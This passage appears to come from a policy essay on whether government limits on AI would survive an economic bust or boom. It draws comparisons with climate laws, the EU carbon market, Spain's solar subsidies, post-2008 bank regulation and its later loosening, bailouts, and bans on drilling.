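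In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Skocpol (2013) doubts that the economy was what defeated cap and trade. The same Congress passed a huge health reform in March 2010, with unemployment still near 10%. Democrats could pass that without Republican votes, but cap and trade needed some, because Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to vote against it. In the House, 44 Democrats did, and the bill passed only because eight Republicans voted for it. In the Senate, Republicans who had once sponsored climate bills, including John McCain, stopped cooperating.

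Health reform is an imperfect comparison, since it offered insurance to people who feared losing their jobs, while cap and trade would have raised their energy prices. But the Senate had rejected cap and trade before unemployment rose sharply. The journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley count three such bills that reached a Senate vote between 2003 and 2008, all of which failed.

Lobbying also mattered, though probably less than its critics think. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports an estimate that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Without lobbying, by that estimate, the bill still had a 45% chance of failing. Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying than those that expected to lose, but the second group's lobbying was more effective.

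The recession may also have hurt climate policy indirectly. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, grew in early 2009 out of anger at government rescues, and it made compromise dangerous for Republican senators. Without the recession, more of them might have been open to voting for climate legislation.

The bill never took effect, so its defeat is weak evidence of whether governments repeal limits already in force. Its cap would have started in 2012, and the Congressional Budget Office put the net cost in 2020 at about $175 per household. Opponents used a recession to defeat a limit that would have cost almost nothing until later. Legislators considering an AI limit in a recession could face the same argument, even if the limit would not start for years.

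### Britain kept its law and Australia did not

Britain passed its Climate Change Act in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Ministers had first proposed to cut emissions to 60% below 1990 levels by 2050. In October, with the banking system close to failure, they raised the target to 80%, and the House of Commons approved the bill by 463 votes to 3.

Britain's Climate Change Act makes governments set five-year limits on national emissions, known as carbon budgets, about 12 years ahead. The recession made the first one, for 2008 to 2012, easy to meet. In 2011 the chancellor, George Osborne, argued against cutting emissions faster than the rest of Europe, and the government agreed to reconsider the budget for 2023 to 2027. It reviewed that budget in 2014 and left it unchanged. But that year Osborne froze the tax on power stations' carbon emissions,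 which had been due to rise, citing the cost to businesses and households. The distant target held better than the tax that companies were already paying. The clearest threat to the Act came in 2025, when the Conservatives promised to repeal it.

Australia barely had a recession, with output falling only in the last quarter of 2008. Even so, in May 2009 the prime minister, Kevin Rudd, postponed his emissions trading scheme by a year and blamed the global downturn. That December the opposition Liberal Party replaced its leader, who had negotiated a deal on the scheme, with Tony Abbott, who opposed it. Abbott won by one vote, and the Senate rejected the scheme the next day. In April 2010, with the economy growing, Rudd shelved it until at least 2013. This time he blamed the opposition and slow progress towards a global agreement.

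Rudd's successor, Julia Gillard, introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne in July 2012, with tax cuts and benefits to compensate most households. Abbott campaigned against it, won the 2013 election and repealed the carbon price in July 2014, saying the average household would save A$550 a year. The economy was growing by about 2.5% a year at the time.

Britain kept its climate law through a deep recession while its main parties agreed on it, and Australia repealed its carbon price during steady growth after its parties had stopped agreeing on it. This suggests that party agreement protects a limit better than economic growth does, though two countries are weak evidence and the British law placed a smaller burden on households in its early years.

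### Spain's promises to solar producers

Spain broke expensive promises in a slump. It had guaranteed solar plant owners a price far above the market rate for their electricity for 25 years. Investors built far more plants than the government had expected. *A Cautionary Tale* (del Río and Mir-Artigues, 2014) calls this an investment bubble. Meanwhile, the prices the government set for customers did not cover the full cost of the electricity system. The shortfall, known as the tariff deficit, became a debt for customers to repay later.

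A recession makes this arrangement harder to fund. Suppose the subsidies cost €6 billion a year and customers use 250 billion kilowatt-hours. A charge of 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour covers the cost. If a recession cuts consumption to 235 billion, the same charge raises €5.64 billion, leaving a gap of €360 million. The government then has to charge customers more, borrow more or pay producers less.

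Spain first tried borrowing, then in December 2010 limited the hours for which existing solar plants could earn the guaranteed price. The decree's preamble, in the official gazette (BOE 2010), attributed the larger deficit to a significant fall in electricity demand during the global crisis, as well as to fuel prices and the weather.

In January 2012 Spain's new government stopped subsidies for new plants. By then the debt had reached €24 billion and unemployment was 23%, according to PV Tech's *Spain backtracks on solar subsidies as €24 billion debt looms* (2012). One analyst welcomed the move because it removed the risk of cuts for existing plants. Eighteen months later the government announced those cuts, replacing the guaranteed prices with a limit on solar investors' profits of 7.4% before tax, according to PV Tech's *Spain passes retroactive solar investment caps*. Investors went to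 international arbitration, and tribunals have since awarded them more than €1 billion.

The recession only partly explains why Spain's subsidy system collapsed. Italy's economic troubles were somewhat deeper and longer, but its subsidy system did not collapse. The economists Mahalingam and Reiner blame Spain's tariff deficit. Climate Investment Funds' *The Role of Public Finance in CSP* points to another flaw, in Spain's support for plants that use mirrors to concentrate sunlight. The government had not limited how many plants could qualify, so the cost overran just as the economy worsened.

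### How the EU carbon market works

The European Union's main climate policy is a cap-and-trade system that began in 2005 and covers about 12,000 power stations and factories. It works like this:

1. The EU decides how many tonnes of carbon dioxide these plants may emit in total and issues one permit per tonne.
2. Governments give the permits to companies or auction them.
3. Every year each plant hands back one permit for each tonne it has emitted.
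4. A company with too few permits has to buy more. A company with permits left over can sell them or save them for later years.

A company will cut its emissions if that costs less than buying permits, so the permit price settles near the cost of the last tonne that companies have to cut. Suppose companies would emit 2,100 million tonnes without a cap, and the cap is 2,000 million. They have to cut 100 million tonnes. If the cost per tonne rises steadily from almost nothing to €20, the average is €10 and the total is €1 billion. If a recession then reduced output and emissions by 5%, companies would emit only 1,995 million tonnes even without the cap, so they would have nothing to cut and the cap would cost them nothing.

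EU leaders agreed on climate rules for 2013 to 2020 in December 2008, during the financial crisis. They kept the targets they had chosen in March 2007, which were a 20% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2020, a 20% share for renewable energy and a 20% improvement in energy efficiency. They also kept an emissions trading cap that would fall by 1.74% a year.

Heavy industry won concessions on paying for permits. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had wanted most factories to start buying them. Germany and Italy warned of lost jobs and burdens on business, and Poland worried about its coal-fired power stations. The final deal let factories facing strong foreign competition get free permits, up to the amount an efficient plant would need, and gave free permits to some power stations in poorer member states. The crisis strengthened the case for these concessions, but the Commission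 had already accepted in January 2008 that some industries might need protection.

Free permits leave the cap unchanged but move the cost from companies to governments, which lose the auction revenue. Leaders under pressure from a recession therefore kept the limit and compensated the companies most likely to fight it.

### A cap that became cheaper in the slump

After 2008, European factories produced less, and emissions fell much as in the example. Figures from the European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012) show how the surplus of permits grew. The supply column includes credits that companies bought from emission-cutting projects abroad and could use instead of permits.

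| Year | Supply (millions) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus for the year (millions) | Total surplus (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,076 | 2,100 | −24 | −24 |
| 2009 | 2,105 | 1,860 | 244 | 220 |
| 2010 | 2,204 | 1,919 | 285 | 505 |
| 2011 | 2,336 | 1,886 | 450 | 955 |

If emissions had stayed at their 2008 level, the surplus of permits at the end of 2011 would have been about 320 million instead of 955 million. The permit price fell from almost €30 in mid-2008 to about €15, stayed there for two years, and then fell to around €5 by 2013. It did not reach zero, probably because companies could save permits for later years, when the cap would be tighter.

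Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in emissions after 2008 the recession explains. The Commission calls the crisis "clearly the major cause". I4CE's *Assessing the factors behind CO2 emissions changes*, which covers the market from its start in 2005, attributes about 300 million tonnes of a 1.1 billion tonne reduction to the downturn and about 500 million to renewable energy.

Koch, Fuss and colleagues, in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, compared monthly changes in the carbon price with economic activity, fuel prices, renewable power and foreign credits. Economic activity mattered most, but the factors together left 90% of the variation unexplained. Doubts about whether politicians would ever fix the market may account for some of the rest.

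The recession made the EU's climate target cheaper to meet. In 2010 the Commission calculated that cutting emissions by 20% would cost €48 billion a year by 2020, down from an earlier estimate of €70 billion. A 30% cut would now cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than governments had originally expected to pay for 20%, but they did not adopt the higher target. The EU went on to beat its 20% target comfortably, helped by the pandemic in the final year.

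### When a recession makes a limit cheaper

The recession made Spain's solar payments harder to fund and the EU's emissions cap cheaper to meet. Spain owed producers as much as before but had fewer sales to pay them from, while emissions in the EU fell below the cap without companies trying to cut them. A steelworks that emits a million tonnes a year and gets 900,000 free permits, for example, would have to spend €2.8 million on the other 100,000 at €28 each. If a slump cut its emissions to 800,000 tonnes, it would have 100,000 permits to spare, worth €1.5 million at €15 each. Its owners could then make money from the cap in a bad year, so they would have little reason to demand its repeal.

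Many AI limits, such as a maximum size for training runs, are ceilings like the carbon cap and would cost companies little in an AI bust. But a recession makes a ceiling cheaper to comply with only if it reduces the activity being limited, so the carbon market would be a poor guide to a recession in which AI companies kept expanding.

The nearest AI equivalent of Spain's promise would be a government commitment to pay someone. A government might compensate the owners of unfinished data centres for a moratorium, or use taxes on AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs. In an AI bust, those payments would come due while tax revenue was shrinking, and the government would be tempted to cut them, as Spain did. Fixed fees for safety tests are somewhere in between, because they would not rise in a slump but would take a larger share of a struggling company's income.

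### The fight over withholding permits

A price of €5 gave companies little reason to invest in cleaner plants. The surplus would also outlast the recession, because companies could use their saved permits once output recovered. An AI law that let companies save unused training allowances during a bust would have the same weakness, since they could use all of them in the next boom.

In 2012 the Commission proposed postponing auctions of about 900 million permits, a plan known as backloading. This would have raised the price temporarily without changing the total number of permits. On 16 April 2013 the European Parliament rejected the plan by 334 votes to 315. According to the BBC's *EU parliament rejects plan to boost carbon trading*, energy-intensive companies had argued that the price was low because Europe was in a slump, and that more expensive permits would put them at a disadvantage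 to American rivals with cheap shale gas. Out-Law News (2013) reported that other opponents thought interfering with supply would damage confidence in the market.

The price of an EU carbon permit fell from more than €4.50 to a record low of €2.63 after MEPs voted against reforming the emissions trading system (TEI Times, *Carbon prices hit all-time low after MEPs reject EU ETS reform*). The economy had not changed that day, so most of the fall must have come from traders changing their beliefs about politicians.

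On 3 July Parliament reversed itself and backed an amended version of the back-loading proposal by 344 votes to 311 (European Parliament, *Greenhouse gas emission allowance trading*, 2013). The Commission could postpone auctions only in exceptional circumstances and after assessing the effect on industry (Argus, *EU vote paves way for ETS surplus fix*, 2013). Parts of the main centre-right group still objected to raising energy prices during the recession. Some of its hardliners had voted against a compromise, and Parliament then passed a stronger text than the one they had rejected (ICIS, *European Parliament backs new carbon back-loading proposal*, 2013).

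The recession had made the emissions cap cost so little that nobody needed to repeal it. But it had also made the cap hard to fix, because any attempt to make it work again looked like a price increase in hard times.

The EU made a lasting repair to its carbon market as the economy recovered. In January 2014 the Commission proposed a market stability reserve. Under its formula, which has applied since 2019, the EU moves some of the permits due for auction into the reserve when companies hold more than 833 million unused permits, and releases some when that surplus falls below 400 million. The EU also put the 900 million postponed permits into the reserve, and in 2018 it agreed to cancel much of what the reserve held. The permit price passed €20 that year and €100 in February 2023.

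By removing surplus permits after a slump, the reserve keeps the cap effective but takes away some of the relief that had made the cap painless. The pandemic recession briefly tested the system. The permit price fell by about 40% in March 2020 but recovered by the summer, and in December EU leaders raised their 2030 target from a 40% cut in emissions to 55%. *EU climate and energy governance in times of crisis* (2021), which introduces a collection of studies, reports that most of the studies found that EU climate policy advanced despite crises, and sometimes because of them.

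### Counting the weaker laws

Each retreat described so far had its own politics, and a sceptic could easily choose other cases.

| Retreat | Who decided | Reason they gave | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU free permits, December 2008 | National leaders and Parliament | Jobs and foreign competition | Recession |
| Australia's one-year delay, May 2009 | Rudd | Global recession | Weak growth |
| Australia's longer delay, April 2010 | Rudd | Opposition in parliament, slow global talks | Growth |
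| US bill, July 2010 | Senate | Jobs and energy costs, according to opponents | High unemployment, slow recovery |
| Spain's solar cuts, 2010 to 2014 | Two governments | Tariff deficit, falling demand | Recession for most of the period |
| Vote against withholding permits, April 2013 | European Parliament | Energy costs, confidence in the market | Slump |
| Australia's repeal, July 2014 | Abbott | Household bills | Growth |

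A count of every law is harder to skew than a selection of examples. Burns, Eckersley and Tobin (2019), in *EU environmental policy in times of crisis*, scored all 68 environmental proposals that the Commission made and the EU adopted between September 2004 and July 2014. A proposal scored 1 if it weakened existing protection, 2 if it was neutral and 4 if it was moderately ambitious; the most ambitious would have scored 5. The average fell from 3.00 in the first five years to 2.34 in the second five. The number of proposals that weakened protection rose from two to six, and the number that were moderately ambitious fell from 11 to four.

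Burns and colleagues distinguish active dismantling, in which a government removes or weakens a law, from dismantling by default, in which it proposes weaker new laws or none. They found little active dismantling. The Commission did weaken rules on emissions from tractors and other off-road machines, citing the cost to industry. But Parliament and national governments, which had to approve each proposal, strengthened the proposals slightly on average, even after the crisis.

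The fall in ambition may have other causes. The researchers interviewed 46 people involved in EU policy, and most thought the crisis had played a part. Some also said that long-standing opponents of regulation had used the crisis as an excuse, that the EU had admitted poorer members with other priorities, or that it already had laws on most environmental problems. The count cannot separate these causes because there is no comparable Europe that avoided the recession.

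Burns and Tobin (2019), in *Crisis, Climate Change and Comitology*, applied a similar scale to 57 EU climate measures from 1998 to 2015. After May 2009 the EU adopted more measures each year (4.41, up from 2.45), but their average score fell from 3.11 to 2.31. Roughly a quarter of that fall came from a larger share of technical rules, which normally score low because they only fill in the details of a law. If the mix had stayed the same, the average would have been about 2.51.

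Only four of the 57 measures weakened existing policy, and all four came after the crisis began. None was a simple response to the recession. One exempted military, firefighting and some other flights from the carbon market, and another corrected Denmark's allocation of permits. A third set common rules for the free permits that industry had won in December 2008. The last delayed bringing flights from outside Europe into the carbon market, after China, the United States and other countries had objected.

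Three of the four went through technical committees, where they attracted much less attention than a new law would have. AI limits also depend on technical details. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission change the training computation threshold above which a model faces stricter duties. In a recession, the Commission could raise that threshold without a repeal vote, although Parliament or national governments could still object.

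## Financial rules after 2008: tightened first, loosened later

On 21 July 2010, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the most far-reaching overhaul of American financial regulation since the 1930s. The next day the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on the climate bill. Both bills needed 60 votes in the same Senate, with unemployment above 9%. But voters mostly blamed the recession on the banks, not on the industries the climate bill would have regulated. In *Regulatory Cycles*, a study for the IMF, Dagher (2018) notes that more than 60% of Americans approved of the financial bill, while just over 40% supported the next most popular bill of the time.

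Regulators gave banks some relief during the crash, then tightened the rules while the economy was weak. Since then they have loosened the rules, with interruptions. Bank regulation therefore doesn't fit the idea that governments simply drop costly rules in a recession.

### Relief during the crash

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, including mortgage bonds it bought for $20 billion. In a panic, the bonds would sell for $15 billion. If the bank has to count the whole $5 billion difference as a loss, its capital falls to $3 billion, and it may have to stop lending or close.

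In March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets American accounting standards, to change its rules quickly or Congress would act. On 2 April the board gave banks more freedom to estimate what their assets were worth when markets were not working normally. It also let a bank that did not expect to sell its bonds deduct from its earnings only the losses it expected from borrowers' defaults. If those losses came to $1 billion, regulators would credit the bank in the example with $7 billion of capital instead of $3 billion, even though it held the same bonds.

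Economists call this kind of relief forbearance. An AI regulator could grant it in a recession by extending the deadline for a safety test or waiving a fee. Such relief can outlast the emergency if it has no end date, and the accounting change had none. During the pandemic, by contrast, the Federal Reserve let large banks leave government bonds and reserves out of one capital calculation for a year. The exemption ended on schedule in March 2021, although banks had asked for more time.

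### Tighter rules in a weak economy

In 2010, regulators from the main economies agreed on Basel III, a set of global bank standards. It raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a buffer. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act added stricter supervision of large banks, a consumer protection agency and a procedure for closing big financial firms that fail.

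Capital rules are harder to meet in a slump, because losses reduce banks' capital just when investors are reluctant to supply more. The carbon cap, by contrast, became cheaper to meet in the same recession. Governments tightened capital rules even as they became more expensive to meet, which is fairly strong evidence that a recession does not always weaken regulation.

But they also postponed much of the cost. Banks had until 2019 to meet Basel III in full. Dodd-Frank required regulators to write 390 further rules, and by the end of 2015 they had finished 267 and had not yet proposed 83, according to Dagher. A government that wanted to limit AI during a recession could likewise pass the law at once and phase in the expensive parts, though opponents would then have years to weaken them.

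The rules eventually made banks safer. The largest American banks' capital rose from low single digits to about 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to *Courting crisis*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking that argues against the recent cuts.

### The long loosening

| Date | Change | Direction | Economy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Accounting relief for falling assets | Looser | Deep recession |
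| 2010 | Dodd-Frank and Basel III | Tighter | US unemployment above 9% |
| April 2012 | US JOBS Act | Looser | US unemployment above 8% |
| January 2013 | Softer Basel liquidity rule | Looser | Euro area in recession |
| May 2018 | Higher US threshold for strict supervision | Looser | US unemployment below 4% |
| June 2023 | British duty to promote competitiveness | Looser | Britain barely growing |
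| July 2023 | US plan for higher capital, never adopted | Tighter | US growth, after bank failures |
| 2025 and 2026 | US capital and stress-test changes | Looser | AI boom |

The loosening began well before the American economy had recovered. The JOBS Act let smaller companies raise money from investors with less disclosure, and its supporters promised it would create jobs. Coffee (2018), a law professor at Columbia, writes that American financial rules have moved almost entirely towards deregulation since the act passed.

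In January 2013, the Basel regulators softened a rule meant to help banks survive a month-long run by depositors. Originally, a bank had to assume that depositors would withdraw at least 5% of its most stable household deposits, so it needed at least $5 billion of cash or easily sold assets for every $100 billion of those deposits. The revision lowered the figure to 3% for some insured deposits and let banks meet only 60% of the requirement in 2015, when it took effect. For $100 billion of deposits that qualified for the lower rate, a bank then needed $1.8 billion. Regulators said they did not want the rule to hold back lending during the recovery.

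Congress loosened the rules most in 2018, when it raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Members of both parties voted for the change. The Fed could still apply strict rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but in 2019 it exempted many of them from some of the most demanding rules.

Silicon Valley Bank was one beneficiary. Its chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015. The bank invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The looser rules let it exclude some of these losses from its regulatory capital. In March 2023, with about $209 billion of assets, it failed after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. In a review, the Fed blamed the bank's managers first, but also slow supervisors and the rule changes of 2018 and 2019.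 Stricter rules might have exposed the weakness earlier, though they might not have saved the bank.

The failure briefly strengthened the case for tighter rules. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, proposed raising capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%. After fierce lobbying, he cut the proposed increase to 9% in 2024, but regulators adopted neither version, according to Banking Dive.

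Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, has moved to loosen the rules. In November 2025, the Fed relaxed the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of risk. In a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr, still on the board, objected that the change depleted the largest banks' capital cushions "without a clear offsetting benefit". In March 2026, regulators issued three more proposals to lower capital requirements, aiming to boost lending, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Barr cast the only dissenting vote at the Fed.

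The proposals would cut the capital required of the eight largest American banks by 6%, according to a speech published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks. A bank that had to hold $100 billion would have needed about $119 billion under Barr's first plan, but would need about $94 billion under the new proposals. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) notes that banks could use the freed money for dividends and share buybacks as well as loans, so the gain in growth may be smaller than supporters hope.

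The March package also responds to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. It would require more large banks to count changes in the market value of bonds they might sell, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which defends the proposals as keeping the core requirements intact.

In September 2026 the Fed finalised changes to its stress tests, which estimate how much money large banks would lose in a severe recession. It will average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote on the new capital rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed is also preparing to update its dollar thresholds every five years, so that banks do not face stricter rules because of inflation and economic growth alone (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB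 Surcharge Framework*).

Before the 2008 crisis, Britain's financial regulator had to consider the country's competitive position. Parliament dropped that requirement after the crisis, then brought back a stronger version in 2023. The two main financial regulators must now promote international competitiveness and growth, as long as this is compatible with their main duties, such as keeping banks safe. A government could give an AI regulator the same duty without repealing any limits on AI, and the regulator might then interpret those limits more leniently.

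Governments loosened rules in weak economies as well as in booms. Britain was stagnating in 2023, and much of Europe was in recession in 2013. Time since the crisis explains the sequence at least as well as economic conditions do. Sixteen business groups argued in December 2025 that a review was due because stricter regulation was more than 15 years old, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). An opening statement at the Fed's March meeting also noted that "almost two decades" had passed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026). The economic argument that looser rules would bring more lending and more jobs was much the same in good years and bad.

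### Why reforms fade

Coffee calls the pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a crash, public anger allows politicians to pass reforms over the industry's objections. Then the public loses interest, while banks keep paying lobbyists. Agencies write the detailed rules half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and legislators begin to repeal the reforms. Coffee describes preventing financial crises as a "political orphan" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), a summary of his argument. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because safer banking can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

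Reform can also lose support without any lobbying. Aizenman (2009), in *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation*, models voters who do not know how likely a crisis is and revise their estimate each year. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the financial system is either fragile, with a 10% chance of a crisis each year, or safe, with a 1% chance, and people begin by thinking the two equally likely. They put the yearly risk at 5.5%. After *n* years without a crisis, the probability that the system is fragile is:

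0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.9ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ)

After ten calm years this is 28%, and people put the yearly risk at 3.5%. After 20, they put it at 2.2%. If a crisis costs 10% of a year's income and a rule that prevents it costs 0.3% a year, the rule is worth having only when the yearly risk is above 3%. Voters would therefore turn against it after 14 calm years. A crisis in the twenty-first year would raise their estimate to 6.4%, and they would want the rule back.

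Those voters reason correctly if no rule was in force. But if the rule was preventing every crisis, the calm years are not evidence that the system is safe, and the estimate should have stayed at 5.5%. In a later essay, Aizenman calls this a paradox because people see less need for a regulator the better it does its job.

Politicians may amplify the cycle of tightening and loosening. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters their competence. In an earlier version, as Dagher describes it, they deregulate too much when people are optimistic and regulate too much after a crash.

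Some of the loosening may have been sensible. Romano argues in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* that the law is costly to implement because of its political origins. Legislators who hurriedly write a law after a crash can easily misjudge what caused it, and later changes may correct their mistakes. The same would apply to an AI law that Congress passed within weeks of an accident.

### Three centuries of booms and crashes

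Dagher looked for the cycle in ten of history's most famous booms and crashes: the South Sea Bubble of 1720, the English crisis of 1825, the American crash of 1929, the Japanese, Swedish and South Korean crises of the 1990s, the dot-com boom, and the housing booms in the United States, Ireland and Spain before 2008.

In most of these crises, governments had loosened financial rules or supervision during the boom, often while subsidising credit. Politicians and financiers grew closer, sometimes corruptly. After the crash, voters usually voted out the governing party, and its successors tightened the rules even though credit was already scarce. Governments sometimes loosened those rules again during the next boom.

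The two English cases show how long loosening can take. The Bubble Act of 1720 required Parliament's approval for new companies with tradable shares. The South Sea Company had pushed for the law to keep rivals from competing for investors' money. The law failed to prevent the crash, but Parliament kept it for a century. During the boom of 1825, members of Parliament with interests in new companies helped repeal it. Panic followed within months, and by the end of 1826 close to a tenth of English banks had failed.

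Supervision can weaken without any change in the law. Staff numbers at American financial regulators fell back to their mid-1980s level by the mid-2000s, at the height of the housing boom, and rose again after 2008. If governments hire evaluators to inspect AI companies, the number of evaluators employed during a boom may be a better early warning of weakening supervision than votes in Congress.

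Dagher also finds, from World Bank surveys between 2001 and 2011, that countries tightened financial rules more when a crisis cost their taxpayers more. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank fits this pattern. It did far less damage than the 2008 crash, and regulators never adopted the proposals it led to.

Dagher's study has important weaknesses. He chose spectacular crashes, so the study cannot show how often a boom weakens regulation without ending in disaster, or how often strict rules survive a boom. He also relied on historians' accounts because regulation is hard to measure. Spending on staff, for example, rose at Ireland's regulator during the boom, even as the government boasted of its light touch. Sweden fits the pattern poorly, since it deregulated before its crisis but supervision did not decay, perhaps because the country had strong institutions and little corruption. The cycle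 is therefore common, but some countries may avoid it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The banking case suggests that a recession can lead to stricter rules for an industry that voters blame for it. AI companies would be obvious targets if a recession followed a collapse in their share prices or the mass replacement of workers by AI, but much less so if an oil shock caused it.

But voters who blame an industry want rules against the harm they suffered. After the dot-com crash and the accounting scandals around it, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on companies' accounting and did not regulate the internet. An AI bust might similarly lead to limits on borrowing for data centres, or to stricter disclosure by AI companies, without any rules on dangerous models. Borrowing limits would still slow construction, though a rich company could keep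 training models with its own money.

Dodd-Frank followed a disaster, whereas many AI limits guard against disasters that have not happened. A limit that worked perfectly would prevent the very crisis that renews support for regulation in Aizenman's model. Smaller accidents might also renew support, but the proposals that followed Silicon Valley Bank's failure lost momentum within about two years. Requiring companies to report accidents and near misses could help by giving the public some evidence of danger in calm years.

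AI's unpopularity is a point in favour of limits. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, even though they haven't lived through an AI crisis. But Dagher cites polls suggesting that support for financial regulation declined after 2012 as the economy recovered. Concern about the pace of AI could also fade if AI made people richer and nothing went badly wrong.

If it did fade, limits that had lasted through a bust might be loosened in the next boom. Models would probably be far more capable by then, so the limits would weaken when they mattered more. The current boom may already be testing financial rules in this way. Bowman (2026) told Congress in June that bank lending to non-bank financial firms had grown rapidly in recent years. Some of these firms lend to data-centre projects, and regulators are lowering banks' capital requirements while that debt builds up.

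An independent regulator may not be enough to protect a limit. The Fed does not depend on Congress for its annual budget, and its governors serve long terms. Yet within three years it went from proposing a 19% increase in bank capital requirements to proposing a cut, after a president chose a new vice chair for supervision.

Inflation pushes more banks over a fixed dollar threshold, so a banking rule becomes stricter if nobody updates it. An AI rule with a fixed computation threshold becomes looser, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and increasingly powerful models fall below the threshold. Legislators would have to lower it to keep the rule equally strict.

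### Rescue instead of limits

Governments in a financial crisis also rescue firms they consider too important to fail. In 2008 and 2009, the United States took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, bought shares in hundreds of banks and became the majority owner of General Motors. A government facing an AI bust could lend to developers, guarantee their debts or promise to buy their services. It might impose new limits at the same time, or it might avoid them to help the industry survive.

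An AI company's failure would spread more slowly than a bank's. Depositors who see one bank fail may empty their accounts at another the same day. If an AI developer failed, a rival could buy its models and rent its data centres, which is roughly why David Sacks said the country did not need a bailout. A rescue would be easier to justify if hospitals or the armed forces could not easily replace the developer's models, or if its lenders were about to fail too.

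Five years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, Congress decided that banks of its size did not automatically need the strictest supervision. When the bank failed, regulators guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, but did not protect its shareholders. A government could similarly protect a failed AI company's customers without saving its shareholders, by paying to keep the company's models running until customers could switch.

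A boom can grow bigger when lenders expect a rescue. Barth, Caprio and Levine argue in *Misdiagnosis* that American authorities worsened the problem of firms that are too big to fail by signalling that they would probably save such firms again. Suppose lenders to a data-centre developer accept 6% interest instead of 7% because they expect the government to repay them if the developer cannot. On an $8 billion loan, the developer saves $80 million a year and can afford to build more. A later limit on AI would then threaten more debt, some of which would effectively be the government's.

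Safety conditions attached to a rescue might not last. In February 2009, Congress restricted executives' pay at banks that had taken public money. By June, ten large banks had permission to repay $68 billion, which they wanted to do partly to escape the restrictions. An AI company that admitted outside evaluators as a condition of a rescue loan could try to remove them once private investors returned, unless a separate law required them to stay.

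Dodd-Frank requires the largest banks to write plans for their own orderly failure. Governments could require AI companies to do the same, explaining who would serve their customers, guard their trained models and pay their safety staff if they ran out of money. A plan would cost little to write during a boom, and it would give ministers an alternative to a rescue or a chaotic collapse if the company failed in a later downturn.

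## Bans on drilling and nuclear power under economic pressure

The main economic loss from a ban on new drilling is the gain from business that never starts. The same is true of a pause in AI training, so these bans are a closer comparison than carbon permits and bank capital rules, which raise the cost of business that continues. Of seven well-known bans that came under economic pressure, governments dropped three and kept four, though one of the four has little practical effect. These cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often such bans survive. The pressure also came mostly from energy shortages, which differ from recessions.

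### Offshore drilling in the United States

Congress began restricting drilling off the American coast in 1981, and President George H. W. Bush added an executive ban in 1990. Together, the two measures closed 85% of coastal waters (JURIST, *Bush lifts executive order banning offshore oil drilling*, 2008). In early July 2008, petrol averaged more than $4.07 a gallon, up $1.09 in a year (ENS, *Bush Removes Executive Ban on Offshore Oil Drilling*, 2008).

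On 14 July President George W. Bush lifted his father's ban. He had planned to wait for Congress to lift its own ban first, but complained that it had done nothing for almost a month while prices rose (Bush (2008), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The closed areas could eventually produce nearly ten years' worth of American output at the 2008 rate, according to Bush (2008), in *The President's Radio Address*. That is about 18 billion barrels, worth $1.8 trillion at $100 each before extraction costs, but extraction would take several decades and none of the oil could have reached petrol stations that summer.

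Congress let its ban on offshore drilling expire without voting to repeal it. Legislators had attached the ban to the Interior Department's annual budget for 26 years (Hagerty, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, 2010). In September 2008, weeks before an election, they left it out of a bill to keep the government running. The Atlantic and Pacific coasts opened, though nearly all of the eastern Gulf of Mexico stayed closed (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Renewing the ban would have required the signature of a president who opposed it. An AI limit that expires every year would have the same weakness, because its opponents would only have to block the renewal.

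### Paying Ecuador not to drill

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. This was a fifth of the country's reserves, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador*. The campaign group Amazon Watch says he asked other countries for $3.6 billion over 13 years in return, about half the income Ecuador would give up.

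After six years Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the total (*Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme*, 2013). Governments and other donors had pledged only $116 million, according to The Independent's *The world has failed us*. Correa, who had proposed the plan, dissolved it in August 2013. "We weren't asking for charity," he said in a televised speech (PBS, 2013). Ecuador was not in recession at the time.

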